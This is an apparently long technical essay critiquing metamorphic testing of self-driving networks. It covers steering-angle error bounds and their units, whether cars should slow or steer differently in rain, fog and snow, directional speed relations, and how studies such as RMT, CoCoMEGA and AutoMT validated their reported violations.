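Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their degrees are at the front wheels or at the steering wheel. Tian and colleagues give a front-wheel scale for the same data that runs 25° to either side. On that scale, two outputs can differ by more than 40° only if one is past 15° to the left and the other past 15° to the right. Autumn would have to steer as sharply as at a street corner on thousands of sunny frames, in what Zhang and colleagues describe as highway driving. That is not believable for a network that did well in the contest, so either its outputs went far outside the range or the angles are not front-wheel angles.

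Other papers that use the data suggest that the labels measure the steering wheel's angle. Valiente and colleagues call them steering-wheel angles in radians, and their histogram leaves out angles beyond 1 radian (57 degrees), which is further than an ordinary car's front wheels can turn. *Deep Steering* (Chi and Mu, 2017) also treats the Udacity task as predicting the steering-wheel angle, with labels from the car's internal data network. The one exception is *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019), which describes the labels as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. But a label of 1 would then mean a turning radius of one metre, which is too tight for a car, so this description seems to have been carried over from NVIDIA's own data.

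If the angles are at the steering wheel, "over 40°" is a much smaller swerve than it sounds. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, the bounds of 10° to 40° shrink to 0.7° to 2.7° at the front wheels. Zhang and colleagues may also have followed DeepTest and multiplied the raw outputs by 25 to get degrees. If so, and if the raw outputs were really radians at the steering wheel, the bounds come to 1.5° to 6.1° at the front wheels.

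If the unit turns out to be wrong, a reader can relabel the four columns and still use the table. With only one count at one bound, a reader who found the unit wrong would know how many images exceeded some other bound, but couldn't work out how many exceeded the intended one.

### What changed between the preprint and the published article

Zhang and colleagues report the same counts in both versions, but only the preprint justifies the bound by appealing to a safe zone for small changes in steering. The conference article drops that sentence and just defines a network as consistent if its prediction stays within certain error bounds. This removes the only link between ε and safety, which was already weak because the preprint doesn't argue that 10° is inside the safe zone or that 40° is outside it.

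The article also adds a warning that the generator may lose trees or cars from the scene, which would undermine the relation, and a second tool that rejects images too unlike the training data. In a trial on real footage, a suggested cut-off rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The generated rain imitates the same footage, so this tool would probably have stopped the network from steering in the rain where the article reports thousands of steering failures. It makes sense to use the two tools together, testing offline and then keeping the system from driving in conditions where it tests badly, but the failure counts then describe conditions in which the finished system is supposed to hand control back to the driver.

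### Five degrees

Later work did not always use a range of bounds. Ao and Pan (2021), in *SMET*, required the steering to stay the same when day became night and when a sunny day became a rainy night. They set the threshold at 5° for steering and at 1 metre per second for networks that predict speed, and gave no reason for either.

Each steering network was tested on 1,000 pairs of images. At night, 13.5% to 17.3% of the pairs violated the relation, depending on the network, and on rainy nights 45.5% to 47.1% did. Ao and Pan conclude that combining changes makes the test better at finding faults. It produces more violations, but we can't tell how large they are. Rain may have added many deviations of 6° or many of 40°, and these call for very different responses.

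The unit also matters, and Ao and Pan describe the output as a steering-wheel angle. Valiente and colleagues trained their own version of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design on the Udacity data, and its typical error against the human driver was 0.098 radians (5.6°) on validation images. One of Ao and Pan's three networks is also of the DAVE type. If it was about as accurate, their threshold was no larger than the network's typical error in good weather. Error against a human driver isn't quite the same as the change between two outputs, but a network with errors of that size can easily change its output by 5° when the picture changes a little.

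On rainy nights, the best and worst networks differ by only 16 pairs in 1,000. Chauffeur and Rwightman were also close in rain at 10°, but the gap between them grew with a wider bound. The rainy-night results use only one threshold, so it is unknown whether a wider bound would have the same effect there.

The network with the fewest violations is Autumn, which had by far the most in DeepRoad. Ao and Pan trained their own copies and generated different images, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. Still, they make it harder to blame Autumn's basic design, and they make a fault in DeepRoad's weights or image preparation more plausible. (The other names are less certain. Ao and Pan's text lists Rambo, while their results table has Rwightman in its place. Zhang and colleagues note that Rwightman's details were never public, so a copy trained from scratch is more likely to be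 Rambo.)

### Reporting more than one bound

Recent driving tests still need a steering bound. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, changes in other road users must not "significantly" alter the steering, so testers have to define "significantly" as a number before a program can count violations.

Outside driving, *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts deviations into four grades, from minor to large, and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. It leaves the cut-offs to application experts, with stricter ones where safety is at stake. Unlike a single count, the grades distinguish a network with fifty moderate deviations from one with fifty large ones. But the cut-offs are themselves bounds, and a reader who would have set them differently can't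 redo the count.

Publishing the deviation for every image would avoid this with almost no extra work, because the tester has to compute those numbers anyway. Anyone could then draw the whole curve and apply whatever bound suits a particular car and speed.

Human judgements could help a tester choose the bound. Liang and colleagues asked people to watch the altered videos and rate, on a five-point scale, whether the network's predicted motion was reasonable. They treated a mismatch between the ratings and the relation's result as a possible false alarm or missed fault. A tester who had such ratings for deviations of many sizes could look for the size at which people stop calling the steering reasonable, and check how many images lie close to it. If the count changes little there, as it does for Autumn in rain, a degree either way hardly matters. Rwightman's count in rain rises sevenfold between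 20° and 10°, so a bound in that range would need a much better argument.

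## Should a car drive the same way in heavy rain?

A car should not drive the same way in heavy rain as on a dry road. A careful driver slows down, leaves a longer gap to the car in front, and may move over within the lane to avoid standing water. A test that required the same speed, gap and lane position as on a dry road would fail this driver and pass one who ignored the rain. Steering should change much less, which is why DeepTest and DeepRoad could base a test on it. But the correct steering angle on a bend depends on the car's speed, so it should still change slightly when the car slows down.

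### Who has made this objection?

DeepRoad makes the claim most open to the objection that a car should drive differently in bad weather. Zhang and colleagues expect "driving behaviors", including braking decisions, to stay consistent whatever the weather. Taken literally, this means a car should brake in heavy snow just as it would on a dry road. Their experiments compare only steering angles, so the objection applies more to the general statement than to the results. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) attributes to DeepTest and DeepRoad only the narrower rule that the steering angle should not change significantly under different conditions.

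Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, come closest to stating the objection. They criticise both tools for supporting only relations in which the two outputs are the same or similar, and take other relations from official driving rules. One comes from German advice to drive more slowly at night, because the driver can't see as far ahead and has less time to stop. But they object that equality covers too few situations, not that it is wrong. Their own first example of a metamorphic relation is that steering should not change significantly when the tester adds raindrops.

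*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* includes a relation in which speed should decrease when the weather changes from sunny to rainy. This relation is incompatible with requiring all driving behaviour to stay the same in the rain.

Hollander (2025), in slides on verifying autonomous systems, calls this kind of mistake a "spec bug", meaning that the requirements as written don't capture what their writers wanted. He isn't writing about rain, but the term fits. If a car should drive at 25 m/s on the dry road and 20 m/s on the wet one, a network that outputs the same speed for both must be wrong by at least 2.5 m/s on one of them.

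### Speed and the gap to the car in front

According to the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, Britain's official advice to drivers, stopping distances are at least twice as long on wet roads as on dry ones, because the tyres have less grip, and can be ten times as long on ice or snow. Drivers should keep well back from the vehicle in front in all these conditions. They should slow down before entering fog, and once in it be able to stop well within the distance they can see clearly.

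These rules are specific enough to calculate a speed from. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road. From 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car stops in about 70 metres. If the wet road doubles that to 140 metres, the car is braking at only about 2.7 m/s². To stop within the original 70 metres, the driver would have to slow to about 17 m/s. Good tyres usually do better than this in the wet, so 17 m/s is at the cautious end, but driving at 25 m/s would still be hard to defend.

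In fog the limit comes from how far the driver can see. With the same reaction time and the same two rates of braking, these are the highest speeds from which the car can stop within the visible distance:

| Visible distance | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 112 km/h | 75 km/h |
| 50 m | 73 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 20 m | 40 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 5 m | 14 km/h | 11 km/h |

By this rule, a car doing 90 km/h on a dry road doesn't need to slow down in fog that leaves 100 metres visible, but it does if only 50 metres are visible. So a test that requires unchanged speed in fog may be right for thin fog but badly wrong for thick fog, and a test that requires a lower speed in all fog may be wrong for thin fog.

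The gap to the car in front is harder to test from recorded images because it builds up over time. A car driving 3 m/s slower than the car ahead takes about 17 seconds to lengthen the gap from 50 to 100 metres. A network that looks at one frame can only contribute a lower speed, and how much lower depends on what the car ahead is doing, so testing the gap itself requires a closed-loop test.

How people actually drive is a less reliable guide than official advice. In *Weather warning for roads as research uncovers extent of dangerous driving*, the British road-safety charity Brake and the breakdown company Green Flag report that more than two thirds of drivers underestimate stopping distances in the wet. Nearly half of 18- to 24-year-olds admit to breaking the speed limit in the wet on all types of road, compared with almost a quarter of those aged 45 and over. Police listed a road made slippery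 by the weather as a contributing factor in 1,292 deaths and serious injuries in 2019.

Drivers who admit to speeding in the wet may still have slowed down, since they may go even faster when it's dry. Self-reports also don't measure how many metres per second drivers slow down by in heavy rain, or how far they move within the lane, which would require measurements on the same stretch of road in both conditions. But the survey does weaken one possible defence of unchanged speed, which is that ordinary drivers often don't slow down enough. If so, ordinary drivers are a poor standard, and a network trained on recordings of their driving may have learned the same fault.

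### The correct angle on a wet bend

A standard formula gives the road-wheel angle that holds a car on a steady bend:

δ = L/R + K·a_y

L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, and R is the radius of the bend. L/R is the angle a very slow car would need, in radians, and has to be converted to degrees. The other term corrects for speed. In it, a_y is the car's sideways acceleration, which equals v²/R. K is the number of extra degrees the front wheels need per g of that acceleration, because the tyres slip a little sideways under load.

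Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a K of 3° per g, on a bend with a radius of 200 metres:

| Speed | L/R | a_y | K·a_y | Road-wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 0.80° | 0.32 g | 0.96° | 1.76° |
| 20 m/s | 0.80° | 0.20 g | 0.61° | 1.41° |

Slowing from 25 to 20 m/s lowers the correct angle by 0.34°, or about a fifth. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, that is 5.2° at the steering wheel. Ao and Pan's threshold for a change from a sunny day to a rainy night was 5° at the steering wheel. On this bend, their test would therefore report a fault in a network that steered exactly as a sensible driver does. Slowing to 17 m/s would lower the angle to 1.24°, a change of nearly 8° at the steering wheel.

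It also matters if the steering doesn't change. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car that slows to 20 m/s but keeps its wheels at 1.76° follows a circle with a radius of 161 metres. Without correction, it would be almost a metre too far to the inside after two seconds.

On a straight road, speed doesn't affect the steering angle, because both terms of the formula are zero. On a bend with twice the radius, slowing down changes the angle half as much. The change is also smaller in cars with a smaller K, and if K were zero, the angle would be the same at every speed. Most motorway frames are nearly straight, so the steering relation is approximately correct across a whole recording.

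Moving within the lane has a smaller effect. If a driver on a straight road moves half a metre sideways over three seconds to avoid a puddle, the front wheels turn by at most about 0.2°, or 3° at the steering wheel. Most published tolerances would allow this. The new lane position would violate any relation that requires a constant offset from the lane centre, but few offline tests of steering networks check the offset.

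### Only the appearance changes

Defenders of the steering relation have a good argument for offline tests, where nobody slows down. The camera recorded the frame at a certain place and speed, and adding rain to the image changes neither. A car doing 25 m/s at that point on the bend needs 1.76° of steering with or without the rain. The 1.41° applies to a later frame, after the driver has braked. On this view, Tian and colleagues were justified in saying that images with added rain and fog should produce the same outputs as the originals.

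The assumption that a car should drive the same way seems right when the look of the road changes only slightly. It is less convincing when the network has learned to drive in real rain.

A network that steers from a single image does not know the car's speed. If its training recordings include wet and dry journeys, it will learn the angles that drivers used in each, and drivers who slowed for wet bends used smaller angles there. Its best estimate for a photograph of our wet bend is then 1.41°. When the tester paints rain onto a dry frame, the network outputs 1.41°, and the test reports a deviation of 0.34°. That angle is wrong for a car still doing 25 m/s, but only because the tester combined a wet road with a dry-road speed. It would be about right for almost every real photograph of that bend in the rain.

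Driving differently in rain is harder to justify for networks that use several images, such as Rambo and Chauffeur. They can estimate the car's speed from how far the road moves between frames, and well-painted rain doesn't change that movement. A network trained only on sunny roads can't have learned to associate rain with lower speeds, so that association can't justify a change in its driving.

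Real weather also changes the grip of the tyres, which the formula takes for granted. At 25 m/s, the car on our bend needs 0.32 g of sideways acceleration. A wet road with decent tarmac can normally supply that. Packed snow, with a typical friction coefficient of about 0.2, can't. The highest speed at which the car can hold the bend is then

v = √(0.2 × 9.81 × 200) ≈ 20 m/s

and at 25 m/s it will slide wide at any steering angle. The correct response was to slow down earlier. Drivers who follow the Highway Code brake on the straight before an icy bend, then steer smoothly round it.

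So if a tester adds heavy snow to a frame recorded at 25 m/s on this bend, "the same angle as before" is correct only if the snow changes nothing but how the scene looks. The test is still useful, because a network that swerves when the verges are white has a real defect. But a pass shows only that the appearance of snow doesn't disrupt the network's steering, not that the car could drive in snow.

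Hu and colleagues argue that the output must stay the same if people can't see a change to an image, and that each type of visible change needs its own argument for invariance. Heavy rain is plainly visible, and the argument for it depends on holding the car's speed fixed. In a closed-loop test the car can slow down, so the argument no longer applies.

### Braking and acceleration

Tian and colleagues tested only steering because their three networks had no other output. They say their techniques "should be readily applicable" to braking and acceleration in networks that support them. The image changes and the search for images that activate new neurons would carry over easily, but the metamorphic relation would not.

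DeepTest labels a rainy image with the human driver's action on the original image. That label remains reasonable for steering because rain doesn't change the road's path. But the right amount of braking depends on grip and on how far the driver can see, and rain changes both.

Suppose a network predicts speed with a typical error of 1 m/s, and the human drove at 25 m/s in the sunny frame. At λ = 5, DeepTest's rule would accept any speed within 2.2 m/s of the human's. A network that slows to 20 m/s for heavy rain fails, while one that stays at 25 m/s passes. Raising λ to 25 would allow 20 m/s, but it would also allow 30 m/s in heavy rain. DeepRoad's fixed bound has the same weakness because it allows equal deviations in both directions. Steering errors can be dangerous in either direction, but speeding up in the rain is much worse than slowing down.

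The defence based on the recorded frame doesn't help with braking either, and it makes matters worse. If the speed stays at 25 m/s while the road turns wet, the driver should ease off. But if the car in the original frame was already doing 17 m/s, the driver might have no reason to brake further. The correct change in braking therefore depends on the speed in the source input, and a tester who doesn't know that speed can't write the relation properly.

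A directional relation is a better starting point for these outputs, although it raises the question of how far the speed should fall.

### When the lane disappears

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* also describes a later relation for foggy scenes: neither the density nor the direction of the fog should affect the steering angle. As worded in the survey, the relation has no upper limit on density, even though dense enough fog would hide the road completely in the image.

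The road still bends by the same amount, so the old steering angle is in one sense still correct, but no driver could work it out from the picture. A driver who steers confidently at 25 m/s through fog that hides the road is driving badly, even if the guess is right. A good driver slows down, stops somewhere safe or, in an automated car, hands over control with enough warning. A network that outputs only a steering angle can't do any of these, so no angle it produces should pass the test.

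The test will still produce passes. If the fog makes every image uniformly white, a network that uses one image at a time must give the same output for all of them. If that output is zero, the network passes on the straight parts of the route, where the original angle was within ε of zero, and fails on the bends, so the pass rate measures how straight the road was.

Snow often hides the lane markings but leaves the trees, verges and other cars visible. Drivers then tend to follow the tracks of earlier vehicles, which may not run where the marked lane does. A good steering angle for such a scene, if there is one, follows those tracks, and it can't be worked out from the sunny original. According to the Highway Code, people should not drive in icy or snowy weather unless the journey is essential.

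Brightness, one of DeepTest's simple changes, raises a similar problem. A driver dazzled by bright sunlight should slow down and, if necessary, stop. The car should steer the same way if the image is only slightly brighter, but if the image is so bright that the road washes out, the right response is to slow down or stop, which the network can't output.

### Repairing the relation

A tester can avoid images in which the lane has disappeared by narrowing the transformation range or by testing only within the operational design domain. Even then, it is unreasonable to require the car to keep the same speed in ordinary heavy rain, so the tester has to apply the invariance to something other than the car's actions.

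Hu and colleagues would end the range where people can no longer perceive what the network has to detect. For steering in fog, a natural limit is that the lane must stay visible for at least the car's stopping distance, which was 70 metres in the dry-road example. Neither DeepTest's fog filters nor DeepRoad's image generator specifies visibility in metres, so a tester would have to estimate how far the lane remains visible in each finished image and discard images where that distance is too short.

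The limit also affects which faults the test can find. If the tester stops at very light fog, the network will pass easily, but the car may have to drive in thicker fog that is still manageable.

A more thorough fix is to apply invariance to the perceived lane. Many driving systems first estimate the shape of the road, then a planner chooses the speed and a controller works out the steering. On our bend, the perceived curvature should be 1/200 per metre in both sunshine and rain. The planner can still choose 25 m/s in sunshine and 20 m/s in rain, and the steering should then differ too. The relation on curvature remains exact, and the tester can judge the choice of speed separately.

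Hu and colleagues apply their requirements to perception in this way, without constraining what the car does next. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes a relation that keeps the lane's direction and angle unchanged while the weather turns to snow, and another that keeps them unchanged while the lane narrows. Any invariance test needs these conditions on the generated image, since a generator that bends the road would make even a perfect network fail. The narrower lane illustrates why perception and action need separate treatment, because a driver might well slow down for it even though the road's direction hasn't changed.

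A network that goes straight from image to steering angle has no curvature output to check. If it also predicts speed, the tester can work backwards from the two outputs. Rearranging the steering formula gives the curvature that they imply:

1/R = δ / (L + K·v²/g)

with δ and K in radians. An angle of 1.76° at 25 m/s and an angle of 1.41° at 20 m/s both give 1/200, so a network that slows and steers correctly passes. One that slows but keeps its old angle gives 1/161 and fails, as it should. This works only if the two outputs belong together. If the predicted speed is a target for the next few seconds and the steering is for the present moment, the tester has to put the car's present speed into the formula.

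The stated operational design domain determines which weather belongs in the test. *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a domain by its infrastructure, environment, constraints, timing and connectivity, with weather as one parameter of the environment. The digital-twin framework accepts a generated image only if it meets every condition in the domain. So if the maker excludes heavy snow from the domain, the steering test won't include heavy-snow images.

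A maker could use such an exclusion to leave out whatever the network fails on. The exclusion is honest only if the car recognises heavy snow and stops driving in it, which also has to be tested. For those images, the correct output is a handover or a safe stop. The boundary also has to be something the car can measure. The Met Office's *How do autonomous vehicles react to the weather?* describes a project with Britain's National Physical Laboratory to find out how well vehicle sensors perform in different weather, and presents this as a practical challenge in itself. A promise not to drive in heavy rain is rather vague until the maker knows at what rainfall the camera loses the lane.

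For a network that outputs only steering, the tester has little choice but to keep the original relation. It is best to use frames in which the lane is visible for the full stopping distance, and to allow at least as much deviation on each bend as slowing down would cause. In the example, that is 0.34° at the front wheels. If the test allowed less, it would penalise a network for having learned from drivers who slow down in the rain.

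## How can a test require behaviour to change?

A test can require behaviour to change in a stated direction. For example, the car's speed must fall when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. Direction alone is a weak requirement, so the tester also needs a smallest acceptable change and usually a largest one. Three published systems test driving software with relations of this kind. Each sets the smallest change differently, and none limits the largest change in its reported tests.

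### Why "slower" is not enough

If v_s is the car's speed in the source scene and v_f is its speed in the follow-up scene, the simplest directional relation is v_f < v_s.

Even a negligible drop in speed satisfies a requirement that the car slow down, and so does braking to a halt on an open road because somebody is standing on the pavement 80 metres away. A car already waiting at a junction violates the requirement because it cannot go any slower.

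A network can also pass by accident, because almost any edit to an image changes its output a little. If a network ignores the pedestrian and its output is as likely to go down as up, it will pass about half the time.

The minimum drop can be a share m of the source speed v_s, so the follow-up speed v_f must satisfy v_f ≤ (1 − m)·v_s. With m at 20%, a car doing 50 km/h in the source test must do 40 km/h or less in the follow-up. RMT, the framework that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2020, computes the drop as (v_s − v_f)/v_s, which is undefined when the car is stationary in the source test. The inequality avoids the division, and a car that stays stationary passes because 0 ≤ 0. A minimum drop in km/h would fail the same car.

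### One relation in full

Here is a relation with all its parts, using invented numbers:

- **Given** a dry, straight town road, a car travelling at 45 to 55 km/h, and nothing in its lane,
- **when** the tester adds a pedestrian at the kerb 20 metres ahead, facing the road,
- **then** the speed must fall by at least 20% and at most 60%.

From 50 km/h, any follow-up speed between 20 and 40 km/h is acceptable. These three cases all get a different verdict from the one that "slower" would give:

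| Source speed | Follow-up speed | "Slower" | Full relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 46 km/h | pass | fault: slowed by only 8% |
| 50 km/h | 5 km/h | pass | fault: slowed by 90% |
| 20 km/h | 20 km/h | fault | no verdict: outside the precondition |

The maximum is the most debatable part. Some testers would rather not penalise braking too hard for a pedestrian, because it is a better mistake than not braking. But a car that nearly stops for everyone at a kerb risks being hit from behind. The maximum also depends on the scene. If the pedestrian steps into the road, the car may have to stop completely, so the tester must remove the maximum.

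### What a minimum does to the counts

RMT lets a tester type a rule in ordinary English, such as that the car should slow down by at least 30% if a pedestrian appears on the roadside. The software parses the sentence, edits the photographs to match, and turns the second half into an inequality. Deng and colleagues tried seven rules on three networks, using 942 road images from the German A2D2 data set. They then varied the minimum drop. These are the shares of image pairs that broke the relation for two of the rules:

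| Change | Network | Any drop | At least 10% | At least 30% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian added | Epoch | 55.3% | 96.8% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Pedestrian added | VGG16 | 8.6% | 88.7% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| Pedestrian added | ResNet101 | 12.8% | 88.9% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| Day to night | Epoch | 93.1% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Day to night | VGG16 | 29.0% | 68.8% | 92.5% | 95.9% |
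| Day to night | ResNet101 | 24.0% | 26.8% | 62.4% | 78.6% |

(The published threshold table has 86.47% where this one has 8.6%. The total of 1,314 violations for VGG16 only adds up with 46 violations here, which is 8.647% of the 532 pairs, so a decimal point has probably slipped.)

VGG16 slows for the pedestrian in 91% of the pairs, so it seems to do well if the test sets no minimum reduction in speed. If the test requires a reduction of at least 10%, VGG16 passes in only 11% of the pairs. In another 80%, it slows by less than 10%, which could mean that it detected the pedestrian but barely reacted, or that pasting anything into the picture slightly lowers its output. Epoch's 55% is about what a network would score if the pedestrian had no consistent effect on its output.

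The night results are a reason to limit how much the speed may drop. ResNet101 cut its speed by half or more on 21% of the images, about 200 of them, only because the scene became dark. Drivers should slow down at night, but a car that slows from 100 km/h to 50 at dusk on a clear road is a hazard. The rule has no upper limit, so RMT counted all of these drops as correct.

Deng and colleagues also tried a relation that sets no minimum drop in speed. The tester adds a pedestrian and requires a lower speed, then moves the pedestrian closer and requires a lower speed still. Three unrelated outputs fall in the right order one time in six, so accidental passes are much rarer. VGG16 broke this relation on 34% of its cases and Epoch on 71%. The relation is a better test of whether the network responds to the pedestrian, although speeds of 50, 49.9 and 49.8 km/h still satisfy it.

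### Slowing down takes time

When a test uses a single photograph, the tester can treat the network's output as the intended speed. In a closed-loop test, a car braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² takes about a second and nearly 12 metres to slow from 50 to 40 km/h, so the test must specify when the car should reach the lower speed.

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tests Interfuser in the CARLA simulator with a tool called CoCoMEGA. Interfuser is a driving system that combines cameras with lidar (distance measurement by laser). Five of the paper's 13 relations require the car to slow down: for a pedestrian at the roadside, a pedestrian in front, a vehicle in front, nightfall, and rain. The other eight require steering to stay the same, two when the weather changes and six when the car or the other road users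 change.

For the first group, the speed must fall by at least 20%. The tool compares the two runs only during the "critical interval", when the car should be slower. This is the time when the car is close to the pedestrian, or the whole journey if the change is rain. The tool pairs up moments from the two runs within the interval and averages v_f − 0.8·v_s over the pairs, where v_s is the speed in the original run and v_f is the speed in the modified run. An average above zero is a violation.

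The interval is a good idea, because a car need not brake for a pedestrian 200 metres away. The averaging is more doubtful, because it can hide late, hard braking. Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s throughout the source run and so should drive at 8 m/s or less near the pedestrian. In the follow-up, it stays at 10 m/s for the first half of the interval and then brakes to 4 m/s. It is 2 m/s above the limit for half the time and 4 m/s below it for the other half, so the average is −1 m/s and the car passes under the published formula. Counting every negative value as zero before averaging would catch the late braking.

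The pairing can also distort the result. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches the two recordings in time so that the paired values differ as little as possible. This suits relations that require two runs to match, but when a relation requires the speeds to differ, it will tend to understate how much the car slowed. A cap on the stretching limits this error.

Three of the five relations, as published, require the speed to fall by between t1% and t2%, but don't specify either value. The test Yousefizadeh and colleagues actually use keeps a minimum but drops the maximum, so a car that braked needlessly hard for a distant vehicle would pass. This is odd, because they give such braking as an example of the faults that ordinary safety measures miss.

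CoCoMEGA searches for bad cases by evolving the source scenes and the changes to them in two separate populations. With a budget of 200 simulations, it found an average of 3.8 violations per run, counting only those that were fairly severe and clearly different from each other. A standard genetic algorithm found 1.8 and random search 2.1. Because the search targets failures, these numbers don't measure how often Interfuser fails. No method found any violation of the two weather relations on steering. On the wet bend in the previous section, slowing by 20% changed the front-wheel angle by only 0.34°, so a car can slow for rain and stay within the one degree that these relations allow.

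The 20% comes from published work and a pilot experiment. Yousefizadeh and colleagues say that in practice domain experts would choose the figure. They also ignore violations with an average excess below 0.3, about the median, because they consider them trivial. If the unit is metres per second, a car that should have slowed from 8 m/s to 6.4 but only reached 6.7 is exactly at that threshold. It slowed by 16%, so it would have passed a test that required 15%.

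The exact minimum matters less when a test compares two versions of a driving system. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) run the same scenes through both versions and look for cases where the extent of the violation differs. If they compute that extent as CoCoMEGA does, and both versions drive the source scene at the same speed, the 20% cancels out and only the difference between the follow-up speeds remains. A developer can then see that an update made the car slow less for pedestrians without having to say how much slowing is enough, although the comparison will show no difference if both versions are equally bad.

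### Do traffic rules say how much slower?

Traffic law is an obvious source for the right amount of change. AutoMT, described by Liang and colleagues, starts from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Three language models each turn a rule into a "Given-When-Then" relation, another model call scores the candidates with three yes-or-no questions, and the best one goes into a database. A further model then matches a recorded drive to a suitable relation.

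The "Then" part has to come from a short list that includes slowing down, turning left or right, and keeping the current speed, so some of what the rules contain is lost. The red-light relation, for instance, leaves out the requirement to stop. The green-light relation requires the car to keep its current speed, which means that a car standing at the junction has to stay there. Liang and colleagues reply that the matching step filters out unsuitable drives, such as those with a stationary car. The precondition then depends on a language model's choice of scene. In Germany, about one follow-up in ten still failed a check on whether the parts of its relation fitted together.

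If a rule fixes the final state, the tester should use that rule. A car must stop at a red light and must not exceed 50 km/h past a 50 sign, whatever it was doing before. Both are limits on v_f alone, so no percentage is necessary.

Besides the German advice on driving at night, Deng and colleagues quote two rules that don't specify how much drivers should slow down. In New South Wales, drivers should slow down and prepare to stop when they see hazards such as pedestrians close to the road. In California, a yield sign means slowing down and being ready to stop if necessary. The German advice doesn't give a number either, and the testers chose the 30% in the RMT rule themselves.

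"Prepare to stop" does give a number if the tester takes it literally and adds some physics. With one second to react and braking at 7 m/s², as in the previous section's example, the car can stop before reaching the pedestrian only from a limited speed. The required drop then depends on how fast it was going:

| Distance to pedestrian | Highest speed | Drop from 30 km/h | Drop from 50 km/h | Drop from 80 km/h |
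|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 24 km/h | 19% | 51% | 70% |
| 20 m | 40 km/h | none | 20% | 50% |
| 30 m | 53 km/h | none | none | 34% |

A fixed minimum drop of 20% is about right in two of the nine cells, too lenient in four and unnecessary in the other three. This is why the relation written out earlier covers only one distance and a narrow range of speeds. Read literally, the rule is also strict, since drivers routinely pass people on pavements at 50 km/h without being able to stop for them. It suits a pedestrian who looks about to step out. The rule gives only the aim, so the tester has to choose the reaction time and braking, and decide which pedestrians look about to step out.

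Liang and colleagues avoid setting an arbitrary percentage by using the spread of predictions across the six tested networks. The follow-up speed has to fall below the lower edge of that spread. The drop required of each network therefore depends on the other networks tested, even when the pedestrian is at the same distance. A small drop is enough if all six roughly agree, but one erratic network widens the spread, so the other five need a larger drop to pass.

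### Who checked the relations, and who checked the violations?

Deng and colleagues derived three of their seven rules from official driver handbooks and wrote the other four themselves. Even the handbook-based rules differ from their sources. The Californian text is about a yield sign, but the RMT rule derived from it requires the car to slow down for a speed-limit sign. That rule omits the same precondition as AutoMT's 50 km/h relation.

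The relations in CoCoMEGA come from earlier studies. Yousefizadeh and colleagues say they validated them with experts and refined them in the pilot, but they treat this as groundwork and don't report the experts' verdicts. Liang and colleagues went further and had three specialists in metamorphic testing rate whether each relation matched its traffic rule. The specialists agreed in 93.3% of the German ratings and 94.4% of the Californian ones. However, a relation can match its rule and still be a poor test, as the one for red lights does.

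Checks on the reported violations are weaker still. Deng and colleagues recruited 64 people online, excluded those with less than a year's driving experience, and showed the rest 345 image pairs with VGG16's predictions. The raters scored each prediction from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). For most of the rules, the median score for violations was 6, so the drivers thought the network had behaved reasonably. Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that raters saw the violations as likely errors. The sample contained few violations, as they point out, which is a fair reason to distrust the scores but does not justify concluding the opposite.

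The same sample provides no evidence about the 30% minimum, because the study must have sorted the pedestrian cases by the rule without a minimum. Only 5.4% of the sampled pedestrian cases counted as violations, whereas VGG16 broke the 30% rule on 96% of all pairs.

For CoCoMEGA, three safety experts watched videos of the 50 most severe violations. Their average agreement that these posed a safety risk ranged from 4.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale. This is good evidence that the most severe violations are safety risks. The ratings don't provide a false-alarm rate, because the experts saw no mild violations or passing cases, and the videos came with diagrams marking where each violation occurred.

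Only the AutoMT study gives figures from which a reader can work out how many violations were real. Fifteen licensed drivers judged 118 pairs of videos, a mixture of passes and violations:

| | Drivers: unreasonable | Drivers: reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation broken | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation held | 19.0% | 36.9% |

Liang and colleagues call 14.8% the false positive rate, but it is the share of all cases that were false alarms. By the drivers' standard, a third of the cases in which the network broke the relation were false alarms, and a third of those in which it passed were missed faults. The test's verdicts matched the drivers' in 66% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance given how often each found a fault. The drivers agreed only fairly well with one another, so some of the errors may be theirs.

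### Should steering stay the same at a higher speed?

One of CoCoMEGA's steering relations applies when a car has detected an obstacle and is trying to avoid it. If the tester changes the car's speed by some factor, the steering must stay the same to within one degree. Yousefizadeh and colleagues took this relation from an earlier study, but the requirement is wrong in many situations.

Suppose the car has to move 3 metres sideways in a smooth S-shaped path that takes up D metres of road. The path is most curved at 2π·3/D² per metre, and the steering formula from the previous section gives the front-wheel angle at that point. With the same wheelbase of 2.8 metres and K of 3° per g:

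| Speed | Length of the path | Sideways acceleration | Largest front-wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 0.21 g | 4.0° |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 0.48 g | 4.8° |
| 15 m/s | 45 m | 0.21 g | 2.1° |

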